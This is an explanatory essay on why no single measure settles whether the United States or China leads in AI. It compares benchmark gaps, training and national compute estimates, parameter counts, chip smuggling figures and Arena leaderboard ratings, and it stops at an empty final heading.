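# Measuring who is ahead in AI, and why no single number settles it

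## What does it mean to be ahead in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a range of computing techniques for tasks such as recognising images, planning and writing text. Governments treat leadership in AI as a source of economic and military power. Most comparisons are between the United States and China, whose companies are the closest rivals in building general models. Analysts compare the two countries by computing power, test scores, how many months one trails the other, investment, patents and military systems, and they often get conflicting results.

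In spring 2026, two assessments gave different impressions of America's lead over China. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% on a public leaderboard, and the gap between the countries had "effectively closed". On 1 May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that evaluates American and Chinese models, reported that a new Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier in its tests.

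Both figures can be correct. They come from different tests of different Chinese models and use different units, so converting one to the other requires knowing how fast scores rise over time. Even with a conversion rate, the question of who is ahead would be incomplete without specifying a rival, a purpose and a date.

Whether a model is ahead depends on the rival and the purpose, as detailed scores from CAISI show. On a set of contest mathematics problems, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 scored 97%, above Opus 4.6 from the American company Anthropic (92%) and below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (100%). On a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, behind both Opus 4.6 (60%) and GPT-5.5 (78%).

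The date matters because some leads last longer than others. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this episode to argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors. They contrast AI with stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to acquire.

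Strategic advantage is the ability to achieve aims against a particular rival in a way that the rival cannot match or offset in time. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that a country with weaker chips can offset this by linking more of them together or working around the shortage in software. Such a country might lose little by being behind in chips.

### From chips to results

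A lead in AI can arise at any of five stages: inputs (chips, data, talent, money), the trained model, the working system, adoption, and results such as higher output or a better-defended network.

The United States has a large lead over China in two inputs to AI, computing power and private investment, but it trails in energy production. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.88 billion in the United States and $12.41 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, though these figures exclude public money. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010.

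Those inputs go into a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. "Model size" usually means the number of parameters. Training adjusts them to improve the model's outputs, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains that inference compute became far more important in autumn 2024, when developers began to let models use more of it to reason before answering. With more inference compute, a model can do many tasks it would otherwise fail. A single model therefore has a range of abilities, and its performance within that range depends partly on how much inference compute its user can afford.

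Evaluators usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most capable general models at a given date are called frontier models. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. DeepSeek V4 is one of these open-weight models, and CAISI ran it on rented cloud chips for its tests. A national lead in open-weight models is unusual because rival countries can use the models the day they are released.

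A model becomes useful only inside a system that includes instructions, tools, a budget and software. That system also affects test scores. CAISI reports lower scores than other evaluators tend to get on a well-known software engineering benchmark, and attributes this to differences in prompts, surrounding software and the amount of text each model may process.

Then somebody has to adopt the system. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military effect of AI depends mainly on assimilation, and compares a force that cannot absorb the technology to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Adoption can also come well before results. Factory owners first used electricity simply to replace their central source of mechanical power, and Pruet and colleagues suspect that today's users may be making a similar mistake with AI.

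A lead at one link in the chain doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. American developers had 23 times the private investment and seven times the computing power of Chinese developers, but CAISI measured their lead in months. Part of the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap in model performance without it. The order can also reverse further down the chain. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Stanford figures, noted that China still leads the world in installing industrial robots and in patents and publications.

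### A family of technologies

The chain is even harder to measure because AI systems do different jobs, and their results can't be converted into a common unit. An image classifier on a drone labels camera frames as, say, "truck" or "tree", and its users care about the share of correct labels at a speed and power draw that suit the aircraft. A planning system turns a list of vehicles, loads and deadlines into a schedule, which its owner judges by the hours or fuel saved. A general language model takes in text and produces text, code or actions on a computer, and an evaluator might count the programming tasks it completes.

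Even a single branch of AI lacks a common unit of measurement. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on 34 computer vision capabilities. It scored object detection by how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, image restoration in decibels, and depth estimation by relative error, where lower is better. To put everything on one chart, it expressed the best score for each capability as a percentage of a reference, either a specialist model or human performance. The choice of reference can greatly change the result. At locating a described object in a three-dimensional scene, the best general model scored 73.8, far above the specialist model's 46.5 but far below the human score of 95.0.

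Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, and that AI systems are harder to count than ships. He expected the larger advantages in international rivalry to come through the economy as a whole. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, while Russia's grew by 7%. On this view, asking who is ahead in AI is like asking in 1890 who was ahead in electricity. Counts of power stations, patents and electric trams would each have measured something different.

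### One race or several

American policy has tended to treat AI as a single contest. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the reasoning behind such language to beliefs that spread in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that human-level general AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold lasting dominance. If all of that is true, how close each competitor is to human-level general AI matters more than any other measure.

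The usual argument for lasting dominance is that AI will improve AI, so a small lead will compound. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a durable lead, but doubt that the growth would be exponential. They expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where a competitor may be stronger. The disagreement is over whether automated research would speed up progress more than the need for chips and power would slow it down, which leaderboards don't measure.

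Kahl argues that countries are competing in several AI domains at once rather than racing to a single finish line. These domains include frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the integration of AI into robots, factories and weapons. Each country could lead in some of them. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier version of the argument by Kahl and Mitre, lists five races. It gives the United States a narrow lead in innovation and a much weaker position in the military, economic and global-infrastructure races. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety. Kahl and Mitre also quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, whose test of victory was whether 80% of the world uses American technology. That test measures market share, so a country could pass it without having the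 best model.

The domains affect one another. Kahl credits American computing power with allowing larger and more capable models. He claims only that an edge in one domain does not automatically become an edge in another, and the 23-to-1 investment ratio supports this.

Another objection is that general models are taking over the work of specialised ones, which would make a ranking of general models more meaningful each year. Pruet and colleagues take this view, writing that "specialized functions yield to more general systems". Their employer sells general systems, but there is independent evidence for the trend. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) recounts how language processing once needed separate models for tasks such as translation and summarising, which a single model can now do. In biology, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that a large general model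 scored 78.14 on a protein-fluorescence task on which a specialised model scored 2.57, though both had learned from the same underlying dataset. The general model was also larger and had better-written training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality.

Computer vision gives the most useful test, because general models have only half replaced specialist ones there. Rasheed and colleagues found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the specialist model at detecting objects, 89.1 to 78.4, but scored 26.4 against the specialist's 75.5 at picking out described objects in satellite images. For an intelligence agency that reads satellite images, the general ranking would be a poor guide. Letting the general model call a specialist one as a tool improved its accuracy substantially, and the system to compare is then the combined one. The objection is probably right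 about the trend. A ranking of general models already covers far more than it did a few years ago, but it still misses some of the uses a state would care about most.

### What kind of number a score is

Even if one ranking covered everything that mattered, its numbers would support only some comparisons. The standard classification of scales, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946, separates them by the arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a marathon. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

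*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses temperature to explain how reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, fix a scale. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and about 3.5% in kelvin. Only the kelvin percentage describes the temperature itself, because kelvin starts at absolute zero. The other two depend on where someone chose to put the zero.

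An exam mark is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of what the candidate knows. The ten marks between 50 and 60 may come from routine questions and the ten between 90 and 100 from very hard ones, and a candidate who scores zero on a difficult paper may still know some of the subject.

AI scores have the same problem. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts with the conditions for ranking models at all. If model A is more capable than B, and B more than C, then A must be more capable than C. Models with different strengths can break that rule when the task changes. Scores from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, do better and can count as an interval scale. But multiplying every score by a positive constant and adding another constant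 doesn't change what the scores mean, so their zero is arbitrary, and so are percentages of a score. The leaderboard behind the 2.7% also has an arbitrary zero. Part of the appeal of months is that they have a true zero, so eight months is twice as long as four, but the gap in ability need not be twice as large.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) aims to build a ratio scale for AI. It rates tasks by how much of an ability each one demands, with zero meaning no demand. The first version of the scale uses whole-number levels from 0 to 5, and the paper acknowledges that the written descriptions of those levels are ordinal. Treating the levels as more than ordinal is an assumption, though a common one in social science.

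Even on a perfect scale, a score may measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a capability such as reasoning a construct, a theoretical quantity that tests measure only indirectly, unlike height, which can be read off a ruler. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Two common checks are whether its scores agree with other tests of the same quality and whether they agree less closely with tests of something else.

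Many AI benchmarks fall short of this standard. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses convenient numbers, so a high mark does not predict how well a model will handle awkward ones.

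Being "ahead in AI" is also a construct, and it is much less precisely defined than reasoning. A leaderboard that validly measures which answers people prefer may still be a poor measure of national strength.

### Who uses the measurements

Governments still act on these numbers. The Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI says its tasks include assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition". According to Breaking Defense, the plan also has the Defense Department lead work across agencies to assess adversaries' progress.

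Officials can be quick to turn a test result into a claim about which country is ahead. When CAISI published an evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI had compared four American models with three from DeepSeek and none from any other Chinese developer. Lewis warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter for strategic advantage, that someone who selects them carefully can support any story.

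Export policy depends on the same judgements. The Center for a New American Security estimates, Ostrovsky reports, that rules the Trump administration announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than double what Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year. An official weighing such rules might see a small American lead to protect if they looked only at models, but a large one if they looked at chips. They would be short of data either way. Alibaba, for example, is one of the few Chinese AI developers to publish its revenue, but the figure covers its whole cloud division, so it is only an upper limit on what the company earns from AI models.

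## Does a bigger model, or more computing power, show who is ahead?

Two of the simplest figures an official can ask for are the number of parameters in a country's largest model and the total computing power of its chips. Parameter counts misled people in 2021, and computing power totals depend so much on definitions that American and Chinese sources have each ranked their own country first.

### The biggest model of 2021

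On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a laboratory funded largely by the Chinese state, presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Du (2021) wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that the lab had "just toppled OpenAI" at training gigantic models. Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the project, called Wu Dao the world's largest natural-language model. American coverage repeated the comparison. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* described Wu Dao as ten times larger than GPT-3 and able to write text that readers could not tell from human writing.

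None of this showed that Wu Dao wrote better than GPT-3. Du acknowledged that numbers are an incomplete measure, and noted that GPT-3, at a tenth of the size, had the best reputation for generating language. BAAI's evidence of quality came mostly from sub-models built for narrower tasks. BAAI said one beat OpenAI's and Google's systems at matching images to English text, and another, CogView, beat OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.

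BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said at the time that the way to general AI was "big models and big computer". But two years later, in July 2023, the lab launched Wu Dao 3.0, a family of compact models that Chinese start-ups could afford to run. Dilmegani says in *Wu Dao 3.0*, a review on a commercial technology site, that BAAI "quietly shelved" the giant-model approach, partly because American sanctions limited its access to chips. The Chinese model that caused alarm in Washington in January 2025 came from DeepSeek, a company founded after Wu Dao 2.0 appeared.

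### Why a smaller model can win

Parameters are useful only if training gives them good values, which takes data. Researchers estimate the computing cost of training with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying the parameter by some value and adding the result to a running total takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

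In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared an existing model, Gopher, with a new one, Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text.

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
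- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it got 67.5% to Gopher's 60%. It also took about a quarter as much computing power to run.

The DeepMind team fitted an equation to several hundred training runs that explains the result:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

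L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term is a penalty for too few parameters, and the third is a penalty for too little data. Gopher's penalties come to about 0.05 and 0.25, and Chinchilla's to 0.08 and 0.16. Gopher was short of data, and its extra parameters could not make up for that. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute, but this doesn't explain the result. If DeepMind had used that much more compute to train Gopher on more text, the equation predicts that its loss would have fallen by about 0.01, a fifth of the difference between the two models. Other researchers have since corrected the constants, but the finding that Gopher was too large for its data still holds.

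The ten-to-one comparison between Wu Dao and GPT-3 was also flawed because it used total parameter counts, although GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token and Wu Dao used only a fraction. Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count of such a model includes every expert, while its active count includes only the parameters used on a given token.

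DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active. It is almost six times the size of Gopher by total parameters but less than a fifth of the size by active ones. The N in the training formula should be the active count, because using the total would overstate V4 Pro's training compute by a factor of about 33. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026) says Chinese developers have relied heavily on designs with a small share of active parameters because they provide much of the capacity of a very large model with less computation.

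The total parameter count is still the right number for deciding what hardware to buy. At one byte each, V4 Pro's parameters alone take up 1.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. For a model that has to run on board a drone, a small total is an advantage.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is a better measure than size because it reflects data as well as parameters, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a rival's two-year-old model with an eighth of the compute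 used to train it.

Some savings in computing power come from changes to the model's design. Language models use attention, which compares each token with the ones before it and needs much more computing power for long texts. Chan describes how DeepSeek reduced this computation with sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons, and how Z.ai, another Chinese developer, adopted the method. Other savings come from storing numbers less precisely. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking uses four bits per number, though some research has found that such low precision makes models worse. American developers work on the same techniques, but Chan claims that Chinese developers depend on them more because they have fewer chips.

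Reinforcement learning after pretraining weakened the link between compute and capability even more. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, then attempts problems in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, describes the effect in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New methods then improved the later stage so much that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training now needs $20 million and $2 million.

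Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before, usually about a hundred times more with each whole-number version. If the estimate is right, a ranking by training compute would put OpenAI's older and weaker model ahead of its newer one.

OpenAI does not publish these figures, so the estimate is an inference, but it has a plausible commercial explanation. Epoch's analysts think OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's better coding models and had neither the time nor the spare compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. One of them, Josh You, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is another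 case besides GPT-5, since it used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

However, the estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, adding the large model's training compute to the smaller one's total could also reverse the ranking. Epoch did not expect the exception to last, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

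Inference compute loosens the connection further, since extra reasoning can raise a model's scores after its training has ended.

### Counting a country's computing power

A country's compute, like a single model's, is hard to pin down, even though chips are physical objects that someone has to make and sell. Published totals disagree about whether the United States or China has more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by Lennart Heim, says the United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, but its own chart gives 77% for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of 6.4. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, put China ahead, with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" to America's 31%, as quoted in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and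 Liu, 2025).

Even on the lower of the RAND ratios, the two estimates differ by a factor of eight. Qian and Liu quote the CAICT shares without defining "intelligent computing", so readers can't reconcile the figures exactly from their paper. They also report that the United States has 5,381 data centres and China about 449, a ratio of twelve to one. That count is even less useful, because a data centre can hold a few racks of ordinary servers or several hundred thousand AI chips.

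Numerical precision alone can greatly change a total for computing power, because chips perform more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, 990 trillion at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Official and private counts use all three. China's national target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations per second) for 2025 was in 32-bit precision, according to Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares clusters of chips at 16 bits, and Epoch AI converts chips into "H100-equivalents" at 8 bits.

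China's National Data Administration put the country's intelligent computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That would equal about 24 million H100s if the figure is for 32-bit operations, 1.6 million if it is for 16-bit operations, and 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit operations.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) helps show which reading makes sense. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. That implies about 22 million for the world and 2 million for China. The 16-bit reading comes close to that figure for China, while the 32-bit reading would give China more than the whole world has. If the 16-bit reading is correct, Chinese officials and American analysts roughly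 agree about how much computing power China has, and their disagreement over shares is mostly about how much everyone else has.

Estimates probably also conflict because they count different facilities. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) distinguish scientific supercomputers, private training clusters and commercial cloud regions, which do different work and have different users. They note that companies rarely disclose all their clusters or how heavily they use them. A survey that relied on public facilities would miss much of American capacity, which is mostly private. Secrecy can also hide Chinese capacity. The Federal Reserve calls its Chinese cluster figures lower bounds because many systems are hard to verify.

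### Whose chips, and where?

A country's total AI compute depends on whether it is counted by owner or by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In October 2026 Epoch also estimated, mainly from customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 71% and 72% measure different things, since a data centre that one of the five companies owns in Malaysia counts towards the first figure but not the second.

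Counting chips by owner or by location doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that most frontier developers do not own the hardware they train and run their models on. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, neither count includes that computing power in China's total. The smuggling estimate also leaves out such rentals, which were generally legal under American rules when Epoch published the estimate in April 2026.

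Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch's analysts made one estimate from court cases and reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, and another from the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their orders, then combined the two. Their 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mostly because nobody knows what share of the trade investigators detect. Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

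Uncertainty on this scale changes the size of the American lead but not who is ahead. If smuggling were at the top of the range, China would have had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 13% of the world total. A 72% American share would still be more than five times as large.

Some analysts count electricity instead of operations. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's current share at about 11% in gigawatts. Counting electricity favours a country with less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre with about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or roughly 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's 2025 capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts, or almost 900 per megawatt.

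More recent Chinese statements do not support the claim that China has more AI compute than the United States. The National Data Administration ranked China second. In September 2026, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*).

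| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, quoted by Qian and Liu | "Intelligent computing capacity" | 31% | 39% | 0.8 to 1 |
| RAND, May 2025 | Total AI compute, from its chart | 77% | 12% | 6.4 to 1 |
| Wu Hequan, quoted by Li, September 2026 | "Computing capacity" | 46% | 21% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7.2 to 1 |

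Epoch's ratio of about seven to one is the best of these estimates for comparing the AI chips physically present in each country. It has a clear definition, includes chips that China makes itself, and does not depend on which facilities companies choose to announce. But it may slightly overstate China's position, because Chinese chips are harder to use than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

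### How well compute predicts the best model

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Ostrovsky that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". The evidence supports him when developers use similar methods. DeepMind's equation predicts how loss will fall as a developer adds parameters and data to a given design. OpenAI used about a hundred times as much training compute for each new GPT generation and got a much better model each time, until it changed its methods for GPT-5.

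The United States and China offer a rough test, since methods spread between them quickly. The country with more compute also has the better models, but compute is a less accurate guide to the size of the lead. According to Epoch AI, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If compute were all that mattered, and each country's largest runs were in proportion to its national stock, a seven-to-one advantage would mean a lead of about 14 months. CAISI measured a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes a fivefold American advantage, which would mean a one-year lead by the same calculation, but expects China to be only three to six months behind.

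RAND explains that both countries divide their chips among many companies, some of which use them for things other than AI. The best model comes from a single developer, which needs only enough chips for its own project, not the whole national stock. RAND compares this to manufacturing, where a firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product but can't make many products or sell them everywhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that even in the United States, much of the stock is outside the leading laboratories. Distillation may also narrow the gap.

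National compute is a better guide to how many frontier developers a country can support and how many experiments they can run. The American advantage here is very large. Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with about 2 million in all of China.

### The argument from AI workers

RAND makes a stronger case for national compute as a measure by looking beyond each country's best model. Heim suggests treating AI systems as "virtual employees" that each need computing power. A country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many of them, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. So China could match the best American model and still get much less work out of AI. He argues that this advantage would compound as AI raised productivity and the extra output paid for more investment.

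The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. Running a trained model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, since it skips the four that training spends on adjustments. The number of AI workers a country can run is then roughly:

W = (C × u) / (2 × N × r)

A country can run about uC/(2Nr) AI workers at once, where C is its computing power in operations per second, u is the fraction of that power doing useful inference, N is the number of active parameters in the model and r is the number of tokens each worker processes per second. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 98 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens per second, each worker needs about 10 trillion operations per second, so a single H100 could in theory run 200 of them. In practice it runs far fewer because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

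If u, N and r are the same in both countries, the ratio of workers equals the ratio of compute, which is about seven to one on current estimates. A country that could do the same work with half the active parameters would halve its disadvantage. The efficiency work that Chan describes is therefore important, though American developers benefit from similar methods. The share of compute used for inference, u, also varies. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, so its capacity to serve users grew faster than its chip stock.

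To run a model, a chip also has to move parameters and stored text in and out of memory and exchange data with other chips, and operations per second don't measure either task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Chan expects Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's in memory capacity and bandwidth. If so, the gap in how many agents each country can run is probably larger than the gap in operations, and the seven-to-one ratio understates the American advantage.

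The limit seems to matter in practice. A new Chinese cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips could meet 5 to 10% of the country's demand for tokens if it ran only inference, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Meeting all of that demand would take one to two million such chips. Li also reports that China Telecom's research institute expects China's demand for computing power to grow nearly tenfold a year for the next two to three years, far faster than the 177% annual growth in the country's intelligent computing power up to June 2026. If that forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies will have to ration AI or make it much cheaper to run, though they might eventually build enough computing power to meet demand.

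The argument is weakest where it calls running copies of a model "employees". In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its capability index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. For now the equation gives a number of running copies, and their economic value depends on which tasks they can finish without help. A better model could make each American copy worth more than a Chinese one on difficult work, though the two might be worth the same on routine work.

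The argument also assumes that a country's chips benefit that country. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of them outside the United States. American chips also run Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps those models spread. When a Brazilian bank runs a Chinese open-weight model in a data centre in Virginia, Brazil gains the extra worker, but a count by location credits the computing power to the United States.

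## What does a lead on a leaderboard amount to?

Chip counts don't measure how good a country's models are, so most people use leaderboards, which rank models by votes or test scores. The 2.7% American lead that Stanford HAI reported in 2026 comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them.

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena turns these votes into ratings. In March 2026 the highest-rated model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503. The highest-rated Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. The difference was 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

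### How votes become ratings

Arena borrowed its scale from chess, where the Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected result:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

P is the share of contests that the first player should win, counting a tie as half a win. A and B are the first and second players' ratings. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the exponent is −39/400, and 10 to that power is about 0.80. P is therefore 1/1.80, so Claude should win about 55.6% of the votes.

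Arena can't just average each model's wins, because beating a strong opponent should count for more than beating a weak one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site first used Elo's method and then moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a positive strength, chosen so that the strengths best fit all the votes. A model's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. If strength is 10^(rating/400), this is the same as the Elo formula, and a 39-point lead means the two strengths are in a ratio of about 5 to 4.

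In either version, only the difference between ratings matters, and the zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any expected result, but the American lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%, because the 39 points would be divided by 2,464. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating instead would raise the lead to 8.4%.

News reports treated a leaderboard lead as a measure of ability. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) said the gap between American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures came from other benchmarks and were in a different unit. On Arena's scale, the American lead had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only five points behind the best American model. A five-point lead gives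 the American model an expected win rate of 50.7%.

The win rate is a better summary than the percentage, but it is an average over many kinds of request. Claude could win five votes in nine by being slightly better at everything, or by splitting the vote evenly on eight requests out of nine and always winning the ninth. In the second case, if the requests Claude always won were the hard ones, people with hard problems would see a very large gap that the average user would hardly notice.

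Anthropic's 39-point lead over the best Chinese model is also modest compared with the differences among the leading models. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of one another, so the best Chinese model was not much further behind Anthropic than the other leading American companies were. The top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard covered about 46 points, and the margins of error overlapped for many of them.

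### Three per cent of what?

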